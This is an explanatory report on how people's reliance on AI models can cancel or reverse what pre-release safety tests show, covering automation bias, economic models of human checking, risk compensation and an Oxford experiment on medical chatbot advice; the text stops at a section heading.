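# When people's use of an AI model reverses what its safety tests showed

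## What safety tests of a model measure, and what counts as a reversal

Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for safety before release. Most of these tests examine what a model writes in reply to a prepared list of prompts. After release, people rely on the model, which nobody does during the test, and they decide what to ask, how much of the answer to believe, whether to check it, and where to go if the model refuses. Those decisions can cancel the benefit people seemed likely to get from a model with a good score. They can also reverse it, leaving people worse off with a model that passed its test than without it, or worse off with the higher-scoring of two models.

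A result is a reversal only when people's use of a model produces the opposite of what its safety tests showed. Accounts of this research often confuse reversals with results that are merely disappointing. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release or use a model, because a disappointing model may still be worth having.

### How a model-level test works

The simplest safety evaluation is a set of inputs plus a metric. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) defines the term to include both these tests and looser methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

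A model-level test, or output-level benchmark, scores a model's outputs to fixed prompts, with no real user involved. For example, a developer worried that its model will give dangerous advice about household chemicals might write 500 prompts about cleaning products, send each one to the model, and score the replies. Where a question has a right answer, the researchers compare the reply with a key and measure accuracy. To find harmful content, they have people or a second language model label each reply as harmful or harmless. Where the model should turn a request down, they count refusals. They then average the scores over the prompts and compare the result with a standard of what is safe enough.

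The method costs little, anyone with the prompts can repeat it, and it gives different models exactly the same questions. For some harms it may be enough. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize such tests but grant that they work for toxic or illegal text, where the evaluation only has to classify the content. Other risks depend on how a person responds to the output, and for these the metric can measure something far removed from the original concern. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a misinformation evaluation that measured how accurately a model fact-checked human-written information about COVID-19.

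### What the score leaves out

In the cleaning products example, the researchers wrote the questions, so the test doesn't show how a hurried person who has half-read two labels would phrase theirs. Real users may leave out the detail that matters, ask a leading question, or ask six questions in a row. Ibrahim and colleagues object that using a standard list of prompts implicitly assumes that all users are alike. They add that some bad behaviour appears only over a conversation, either because replies that look harmless on their own add up to something worse or because the model starts to behave differently after several turns.

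Scoring a model's reply doesn't show what the user thought of it or did next, whether the model answered or refused. A rater can find manipulative language in a text without learning whether it changed anyone's decision. A user may disbelieve a correct answer and get no benefit from it, or catch the mistake in a wrong answer and avoid harm.

Safety tests leave out what would have happened without the model, and this is the easiest omission to overlook. The same person would have used a search engine, asked a friend, or given up. That is the counterfactual baseline, and the model's uplift is the difference it makes to what the person can achieve compared with that baseline. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly harms people who trust it if they would otherwise have found the right answer 90% of the time. Hazardous instructions from a model add little if the same instructions are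 on the first page of search results.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how safety ratings change when the rater knows who the user is. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. Another language model then rated each reply for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular client, written by professionals in healthcare or financial advice. For clients with few vulnerabilities, the ratings held steady or rose slightly. For highly vulnerable clients, ratings of the same replies fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe), for all three models and both subjects. The gap remained when the team added personal details to the prompts that users said they would be likely to disclose.

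The exact sizes deserve little weight because the team had not formally validated its judge against human raters. Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment is not evidence of a reversal. It does suggest that whether a reply is safe depends on who reads it.

### Four results, two of them reversals

In an invented example, two models, A and B, each answer 100 questions about cleaning products. A gets 90 right and B gets 80, both above the pass mark of 75. Three similar groups of ordinary people then answer the same questions. On average, the people using A get 50 right and the people using B get 60. The third group, which has a search engine but no model, also gets 60.

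| Result | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | People using the model do worse than the model does alone | A: 50 against 90. B: 60 against 80 |
| No-benefit result | People using the model do no better than people without it | B: 60 against 60 |
| Baseline reversal | A model passes its test, yet people using it do worse than people without it | A: 50 against 60 |
| Ranking reversal | Of two models or versions, the one with the better test score leads to the worse outcome in use | A beats B by 90 to 80 on the test; A's users trail B's by 50 to 60 |

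A shortfall is compatible with a large benefit. Had the search-engine group got only 20 answers right, A's users would have been far ahead of it with their 50, and still 40 short of the model. Researchers can find a shortfall without recruiting a single person to work without the model, and for that reason a shortfall alone cannot settle whether anybody is better or worse off. (The Oxford experiment on medical advice, which has a section of its own below, is a well-known case.)

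In this report, a no-benefit result means that the groups did equally well, so it is not a sign of harm. Researchers usually call groups equal when they find no difference too large to attribute to chance, and a small study can easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

The two reversals require different comparison groups. To show a baseline reversal, researchers need a group that works without the model but can use whatever they would normally use instead. If the experimenters forbid the search engine these people would have used at home, the baseline drops and the model looks better than it is. Showing a ranking reversal requires two groups using different models, or different versions of one model, but no group without a model. Either reversal can occur without the other. If 20 were added to the results of both groups of users in the example, A's users would get 70 and B's would get 80, against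 60 for the search engine. The baseline reversal would disappear because both groups would do better than people using the search engine, but the ranking reversal would remain because A, the model with the better test score, would still help its users less than B.

The same reasoning applies to refusals, with harm as the outcome instead of wrong answers. A stricter version of a model scores better if it refuses more dangerous requests, but whether it leads to less harm depends on what people do after the refusal.

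### Five kinds of behaviour that people confuse

Overtrust is believing that a system is more reliable than it is, for instance that it is right 99 times in 100 when it is right 90 times. Overreliance is going along with a wrong output, whatever the reason. A user in a hurry may do this despite having a fairly low opinion of the system.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook a problem the system missed, instead of checking for oneself. A person who skips the warning on a bottle because a chatbot raised no alarm shows this bias whether or not the chatbot is right, but the result is overreliance only when the chatbot is wrong.

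Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect, means behaving less carefully because a safety measure makes an activity seem safer. Someone who knows that a chatbot has a new safety filter might stop taking their own precautions, such as opening a window. Even if the filter works as intended and the user is right about how good it is, the carelessness may cause more harm than the filter prevents.

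Displacement happens when a person turns to another source after a model refuses or fails to help. Someone who gets no answer to a question about bleach might try a forum or a less restricted model, and the outcome depends on what they find there. A model-level test counts the refusal as a success and doesn't measure what happens afterward.

### Where these ideas come from

Concern about how automation affects the people supervising it predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks where designers had automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought this left people with the tasks they do worst. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.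 Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency through lack of practice. Improving the machine can therefore make the person supervising it less capable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training.

She also briefly mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help. This looks like a baseline reversal, though she gives no figures. Performance was worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work, which is nearly the opposite of overreliance.

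In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field four terms for how people handle automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse by operators. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Such disuse would normally produce a no-benefit result, since people who ignore a tool end up roughly where they would have been without it.

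*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how easily a weaker finding can pass for a reversal. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computerised aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, which psychologists call omission errors, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which are commission errors, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. But they did better on the other 88 events, with an average of 83.03 correct responses against 71.85, and over all 100 events they were still ahead, by 88.67 to 83.68.

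People with the aid did somewhat better overall but much worse where it failed. By the definitions above, this is a benefit, with a reversal only where the aid made mistakes. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) appear to report the same experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and they state in the abstract that participants without automation outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect aid. Someone who read only that sentence would classify the study as a baseline reversal.

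The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was 81%. They underestimated the aid and still made errors when using it, so on average they showed overreliance without overtrust. Attention may explain part of this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes complacency as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, and the students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout.

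Safety engineers had meanwhile reached a similar view by studying accidents, which can happen even when no component fails, because the danger lies in how components, including people, interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. Benchmark results for safety or alignment describe one component. Kroll and colleagues consider them necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety.

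*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds on the same tradition to propose a testing framework with three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, and includes model-level tests. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system and how well person and system perform together. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. The human interaction layer covers whether those statements deceive anyone, which depends on who reads them and how clearly the application labels synthetic content. The systemic layer covers whether public knowledge suffers, which depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.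 The layers are not ranked by importance, and researchers can work on all of them at once.

Both kinds of reversal can be seen only at the human interaction layer, or beyond it when many people shift from one source to another. But when Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations from 2018 to December 2023, they found that most examined the model in isolation. Weidinger and colleagues had found the same a little earlier, but the two teams and their collections overlap heavily, so this is closer to one finding than two. The finding is also nearly three years old, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the reliance on static tests as rapidly changing.

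## Theory: how a safer model can lead to worse outcomes

A model that makes fewer mistakes can lead to more mistakes in the finished work if people check its answers less. Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and its users fail to catch half of its errors, so mistakes get through in 5% of cases. Model B is wrong only 6% of the time, but its users have grown used to good answers and fail to catch 90% of its errors, so mistakes get through in 5.4% of cases. This is a ranking reversal, because B has the better test score but the worse outcome.

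The rule behind the example is:

uncorrected errors = model's error rate × share of its errors that users accept

The more accurate model does worse only if acceptance rises by a larger factor than errors fall. Between A and B, errors fall by a factor of 1.67 (from 10% to 6%) and acceptance rises by a factor of 1.8 (from 50% to 90%).

People can't accept more than 100% of a model's errors, which limits how large an improvement they can cancel out. A's users already accept half of its errors, so that share can at most double. A model with an error rate below 5% would therefore lead to fewer accepted errors than A, even if nobody checked its output. Reversals of this kind are mainly a risk when the improvement is modest and people were checking carefully before it.

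A baseline reversal is harder to produce this way. People who accept everything make exactly as many errors as the model does, so if the model is right more often than they would be alone, even blind trust leaves them with fewer errors than before. Something else has to go wrong. The pass mark may be lower than what people manage unaided, or the model may do worse on the questions people really ask than on the test's. Users may also turn correct answers into wrong ones, which the formula ignores, and one disastrous error can outweigh several trivial ones. (Refusals have a break-even condition of their own, which depends on where people go next.)

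### Why people check a better model less

The arithmetic doesn't explain why acceptance would rise. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers an explanation that doesn't require anybody to be foolish: checking takes effort, and the more reliable the AI, the less likely that effort is to pay off. His example is a recruiter who decides which job candidates to interview with the help of an AI. (He also ran an experiment with real recruiters, which comes up later among the experiments with professionals.)

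A candidate's quality, q, is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and a share p of candidates are good. The AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are useless for telling good candidates from bad. As a increases, good candidates' scores bunch towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0.

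After seeing the score, the recruiter works out how likely the candidate is to be good, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter then either follows the AI without effort or examines the application properly, which takes effort C, between 0 and 1/2. A correct decision is worth 1, and Dell'Acqua assumes that a proper examination always produces one, so examining is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when less than 1 − C sure of the answer already, which means that the probability of a good candidate lies between C and 1 − C.

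Greater precision pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1. The AI's advice becomes more trustworthy, but the recruiter also follows it more often. At a = 1 the recruiter examines everybody and makes no mistakes, and as a goes to infinity the AI makes none. In between, the recruiter sometimes follows a confident score that is wrong. Dell'Acqua concludes that the pair's accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision.

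The table is this report's own calculation from his formulas, assuming equal numbers of good and bad candidates and C = 0.1. The recruiter stops examining when the score is below a threshold k or above 1 − k, where (k/(1−k))^(a−1) = C/(1−C) = 1/9. So k is 0.1 at a = 2 and 0.25 at a = 3. The recruiter and AI together err when a good candidate scores below k or a bad one scores above 1 − k, which happens with probability k^a. The AI alone picks everyone who scores above one half and errs with probability 0.5^a.

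| Precision (a) | AI alone is right | Recruiter examines | The pair is right | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% of cases | 100% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.944 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 0.999 |

Between a = 2 and a = 3, the AI's error rate halves, from 25% to 12.5%, while the share of those errors that the recruiter accepts triples, from 4% to 12.5%. This meets the condition for a ranking reversal. The pair's accuracy doesn't return to 99.0% until a is about 4.2, when the AI alone is right about 95% of the time.

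The drop in accuracy is only 0.6 of a percentage point, and it depends heavily on the assumption that people who make an effort are always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and says that with fallible effort the curve would be shaped like a J instead of a U, with the core tension intact. But that tension can become very small. If an examination gives the right answer 90% of the time whatever the score, and everything else stays the same, the pair's accuracy starts at 90%, dips to about 89.5%, returns to 90.0% by a = 2, and reaches 93.7% at a = 3. The same improvement in the AI that lowered accuracy before now raises it by almost four points, because the AI is replacing some human mistakes as well as some human care.

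The result also requires that people would have been careful without the AI. If only 5% of candidates were good and examining one still cost 0.1, a recruiter with no AI would reject everyone without examining them. The AI couldn't make that recruiter less careful, and a promising score might even prompt them to examine a candidate. Many safety problems are similar because harm is rare, so people may take no precautions even without an AI. For example, a better chatbot can't make someone read the label on a bottle of bleach less often if they never read it before.

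### When the lost accuracy matters

The last column of the table shows that the payoff rises from 0.910 to 0.944 when a goes from 2 to 3, even though the recruiter makes slightly more mistakes, as she examines 39 fewer applications in every hundred. People often accept this kind of trade. If they know how reliable the AI is and bear all the consequences themselves, lower accuracy doesn't mean they are worse off.

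The person who saves effort by using an AI isn't always the one who suffers from its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much to verify the result, and an institution that places its own values on success, failure and effort. Because the worker can always ignore the AI, having it never makes the worker worse off, but it can make the institution worse off if their interests differ.

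The loss can be abrupt, as a calculation with the paper's illustrative values shows. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose that doing the task by hand also takes effort worth 4, that using the AI takes no effort or money, and that the worker can't spot its errors at all. Working by hand is then worth 0.5 to the worker, and delegating is worth more once the AI succeeds more than 46.4% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises from 46% to 47%, the worker switches from doing the job to delegating it, and the share of tasks that succeed falls from 75% to 47%. The worker is slightly better off, but the institution, which values a success at 14 and a failure at minus 12, loses nearly everything it got from the work. Workers who are good at verifying do much better. Huang and colleagues find that AI can raise the value of what such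 workers produce for the institution, so the same tool may widen the gap between workers.

Lost accuracy also matters when users misjudge the AI. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who believes that a is 10 when it is 2 examines only 12% of applications. By the same calculation as in the table, the recruiter and AI together are right 80.7% of the time, and the recruiter's payoff is 0.795, below the 0.900 available without AI. If the recruiter had known the true value of a, the same AI would have been mildly useful.

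*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines the effects of this kind of misjudgement as models get bigger. In the paper, a worker with a fixed number of hours decides how long to spend reviewing the AI's attempt at each project. The worker knows the model's scale but has to guess how well that scale translates into success on the task. If the guess is right, a bigger model always means at least as many successful projects. If the guess is too low, bigger models still help, but less than they could. If it is far enough too high, a bigger model leads to fewer successes over some range of scales, and at some scales the worker would do better alone.

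For example, if the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up, Qi and Wang's formulas imply that a worker without AI attempts about 47 projects and completes 32. With an AI that succeeds 26% of the time on its own, a worker who thinks it succeeds half the time stops reviewing, attempts 100 projects and completes 26. A worker who knows the true rate attempts 59 and completes 37.

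On these figures, the worker with the correct belief also has more failures than the worker without AI, 22 against 15. Qi and Wang count a failure as zero, so extra failures do no harm beyond the time they take. That is reasonable for a discarded draft but not for unsafe medical advice, where the harm from more failures could outweigh the higher output. The choice of outcome also matters when people underrate an AI. Dell'Acqua finds that they make more accurate decisions, because they put in extra effort and effort always improves accuracy in his model, while Qi and Wang find that they get less done.

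They argue that people will keep misjudging AI models, because the models change within months and perform very differently from task to task. But a reversal doesn't require overtrust. Huang and colleagues derive one for a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is.

### The cost of keeping people alert

An employer who worries about unchecked errors can pay people to look for them. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, showed that getting people to check becomes harder as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, most checking finds nothing, so an employer who rewards accuracy must offer a large reward to make checking worthwhile. According to a summary of their research in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, an organization may then sensibly delay adopting better AI, let the AI work unsupervised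 and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this in a more general form. The checker chooses an effort level, and the reward depends on the accuracy of the finished work. In their simplest illustration, effort equals the share of the AI's errors that the checker catches, and its cost is half the square of the effort. A little more effort earns the checker the reward multiplied by the chance that the AI was wrong, so a checker who maximizes their own payoff chooses:

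effort = reward for a correct result × AI's error rate

An employer who wants checkers to catch half of an AI's errors must offer them a reward of 5 per correct result if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. With the more accurate AI, the employer therefore pays about ten times as much per task for a tenth as many corrections.

If the employer leaves the reward at 5, the paradox can turn into a ranking reversal. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, it is worth checking everything, and no errors get through. When it is wrong 10% of the time, checkers catch half the errors, and the rest get through in 5% of cases. Below that error rate, the AI improves faster than checking declines, so errors get through in 3.75% of cases when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and in just under 1% when it is wrong 1% of the time. As in Dell'Acqua's model, outcomes are worst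 when the AI's quality is in the middle of the range. The same calculations apply without an employer if the reward stands for whatever a person has at stake in getting the answer right.

Yin and colleagues prove that when checkers are risk-neutral and their reward rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. More elaborate pay schemes could in principle slow that growth, but as long as they reward only observed accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

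Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors, by making the AI give a wrong answer in a random fraction of tasks, and to pay a bonus to anyone who corrects one. The return on checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, whatever the AI's own error rate. In the simple illustration, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 for each correction gets checkers to catch half of all errors, for an average bonus of 0.25 per task. This only works if checkers can't tell the planted errors from the ordinary ones. It is also much better suited to a data-labeling company than to a chatbot with millions of private users, because planting errors would mean giving those users wrong answers.

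Economists had already described the underlying problem. Athey and colleagues showed in 2020 that giving an AI formal authority over decisions weakens workers' incentive to find things out for themselves, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recounts. A firm may therefore want to keep people in charge, or even invest less in the AI's reliability. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives the example of investors who do less research into alternatives. Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025) models a similar free-riding effect in finance. A better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker does nothing, so getting the worker to make an effort becomes more expensive.

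Even well-paid checkers need the skill to notice an error, and Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't practise. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people must handle a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skills as the AI becomes more reliable. Under the paper's formula, if people learn from AI failures as fast as they forget through disuse, they must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time.

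Much of this comes from assuming that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* correctly notes that the paradox remains as long as checking a correct output teaches less than diagnosing a failure, but the effect can be small. If checking a correct output teaches half as much, the required share rises only from 65% to 66%. The amount of practice people need may still be a serious problem, but improvements in the AI would then have little to do with it.

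### Risk compensation

People can also respond to a safer model by relaxing precautions other than checking its output. The economist Sam Peltzman gave the standard account of this in a 1975 study of American car safety rules. Vrolix (2006) explains Peltzman's theory in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. According to the theory, drivers want both safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safety device lowers the risk of each unit of intensity, so a rational driver chooses more intensity and gives up some of the added safety. The theory doesn't imply that drivers end up in more danger than before, and Peltzman didn't predict how much of the benefit they would give up.

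The traffic researcher Evans, on his site Science Serving Society, separates these possibilities with a number he calls feedback, or f. If people don't change their behaviour, f is 0 and the safety measure works as well as engineers expected. If f is between 0 and −1, people cancel part of the benefit, and at −1 they cancel all of it. For instance, if engineers expect airbags to cut deaths by 25% and f is −0.4, deaths fall by 15%. The safety measure does harm only if f is below −1, so a baseline reversal would require a value in that range.

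Peltzman's own findings amounted to an f of about −1 for road deaths as a whole. Using American accident data from 1947 to 1972, he concluded that the rules had no effect on the death rate, but that some deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. This would be a reversal only for pedestrians, who faced faster cars without any of the new equipment. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV infection, describes Peltzman's statistics as since proven wrong.

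The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. His theory, called risk homeostasis, implies that compensation is virtually complete. Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level within a year. However, Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports an objection by the road safety researcher Elvik that the theory can explain any result. It predicts that accidents will stay the same, but if they fall, its supporters can say the target must have changed. Accident figures therefore can't count against the theory unless someone measures the target separately.

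Most of the evidence suggests that people offset safety measures only partially or not at all. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes the compensation it found during the COVID-19 pandemic as "at best partial". *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews mixed research on bicycle helmets. One study found that helmets had no effect on speed, and another found that men, but not women, rode faster with them. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harm. So there is no good reason to assume that people will fully offset a safety measure, let alone more than offset it.

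In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund proposed four conditions that affect whether people are likely to compensate for a safety measure. According to Masliah's summary, people probably won't adapt to a measure if they don't notice it, if it has no physical or mental effect on them, if it gives them no motive to change, or if it applies where others tightly control what they do. These conditions come from road safety, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation, but they do offer a way to distinguish between safeguards.

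Many safety improvements to AI models probably don't make people less careful, because users don't notice them. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. Training that makes a chatbot slightly less likely to recommend a dangerous dose is more like the windscreen. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complexity of AI systems often hides their reliability and safety from users. A badge saying that doctors have tested the chatbot, or a safety score in an advertisement, would be more like the brakes. The psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix also describes, argued that safety declines when people's sense of safety increases more than their actual safety. By that reasoning, advertising a small improvement can be more dangerous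 than making it without telling users.

A safeguard that users notice must also affect them before they compensate for it. A filter that blocks requests for nerve agents doesn't change the experience of someone asking about oven cleaner, but a chatbot that warns about every dangerous mixture might make reading labels seem unnecessary. Users usually have a motive to check less, since checking is dull and takes time, although they have more reason to stay careful when their own health is at stake. How much control others have over their behavior varies more. A hospital can require a second signature before a nurse acts on a model's suggestion, but nobody supervises a person mixing cleaning products at home. Compensation is therefore most likely when visible assurances are aimed at unsupervised members of the public who want to save themselves trouble.

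*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* predicted a similar effect in 2020 for search engines that screen users' queries for signs of disease. People who know about the screening might assume it will alert them if they are ill, and so put off seeing a doctor even when they think they should. But only around 16% of users had searched for medical symptoms before their diagnosis, so the screening would have had little evidence to use for most patients.

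The paper makes this prediction but doesn't test it. A direct test would give people the same model, tell a random half of them about a safeguard, and measure whether that half took fewer precautions. None of the research on risk compensation cited here did this with AI users, though someone may have done so elsewhere. Risk compensation is a plausible way for an AI safeguard to lose some of its benefit, but there is no direct evidence here that it causes a reversal.

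## Experiments with the public: medical advice

People can end up worse off with an accurate model even if they trust it very little, because they may turn its correct answers into wrong ones. This seems to have happened in a University of Oxford experiment, the clearest case of a baseline reversal among ordinary chatbot users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario and to decide what was wrong and where to get help.

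### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details so that participants had to work out which facts mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

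The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Participants in these groups had to consult the chatbot at least once per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked. The control group provided a realistic baseline because its members used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

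Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each answer, participants chose a level of care and listed all the conditions they considered relevant. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

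The control group named relevant conditions more often than any of the chatbot groups. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better by a factor of 1.57 at naming the serious "red flag" conditions. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a level of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

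The experiment therefore found a baseline reversal on conditions and a no-benefit result on care. With 600 answers per group, it could easily have missed a difference in care of about five percentage points in either direction. It also found a shortfall on conditions for all three models, and on care for GPT-4o and Command R+. Llama 3 on its own chose the right care in only 48.8% of cases, which was too close to its users' results to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

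The abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both outcomes, but they were worse at identifying conditions. Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off not using chatbots, which is too strong because chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing care. Care is arguably the more important outcome, since a patient with a bleed on the brain needs an ambulance whether or not they can name the problem. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

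### Where the correct answers went

The team searched the chats for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to estimate how much information was lost before the chatbot replied and how much afterwards.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in a chat with a user | Average number of relevant conditions in a user's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
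| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

On average, the models were about 26 percentage points less likely to mention a relevant condition in a chat than when they had the full scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the chats did.

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but it mentioned relevant ones most often in the chats. This apparent reversal in ranking may be due to chance, because each chat percentage has a margin of error of about six points and the intervals overlap. Any advantage in the chats also did not carry over to the users' answers, since people with Command R+ listed the fewest relevant conditions.

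Some of the information went missing because users didn't type it. In a random sample of 30 chats, Bean and colleagues found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In nine of those, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One user given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the work of turning a patient's experience into a usable description the "preformulation gap". Doctors do this work by asking questions, but medical benchmarks skip it because they start from cases already written up. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that is excellent at diagnosing written cases may still be poor at getting that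 history from a patient.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the sampled chats, they focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and ignored the wider context. One model recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o did not ask the first about this before recommending rest.

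Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

Some chatbot replies make it needlessly hard to choose what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical advice to patients, gives the example of a reply to a vague question about dizziness. The reply contains self-care tips, warnings about when to get urgent help and, at the end, a request for more information. The user needs to answer that request next, but someone who is dizzy while reading could easily miss it.

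Users lost points by leaving out correct suggestions from the chatbot. Overtrust can't explain most of the loss, because the scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses. Users who believed and copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, well ahead of the control group.

Some participants may still have overestimated the chatbots. Two justified their decisions with remarks such as "the AI seemed pretty confident". In Bean and colleagues' post-experiment survey, GPT-4o users were also more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions. But another user seems not to have trusted the chatbot blindly, and deliberately held back information to test its suggestions.

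The chats show why people did worse than the models they were using. They are less helpful for explaining why those people also did worse than the control group, because there are no equivalent records of what that group read. An NHS page may make it easier to compare symptoms with a list, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How poorly other tests predicted the result

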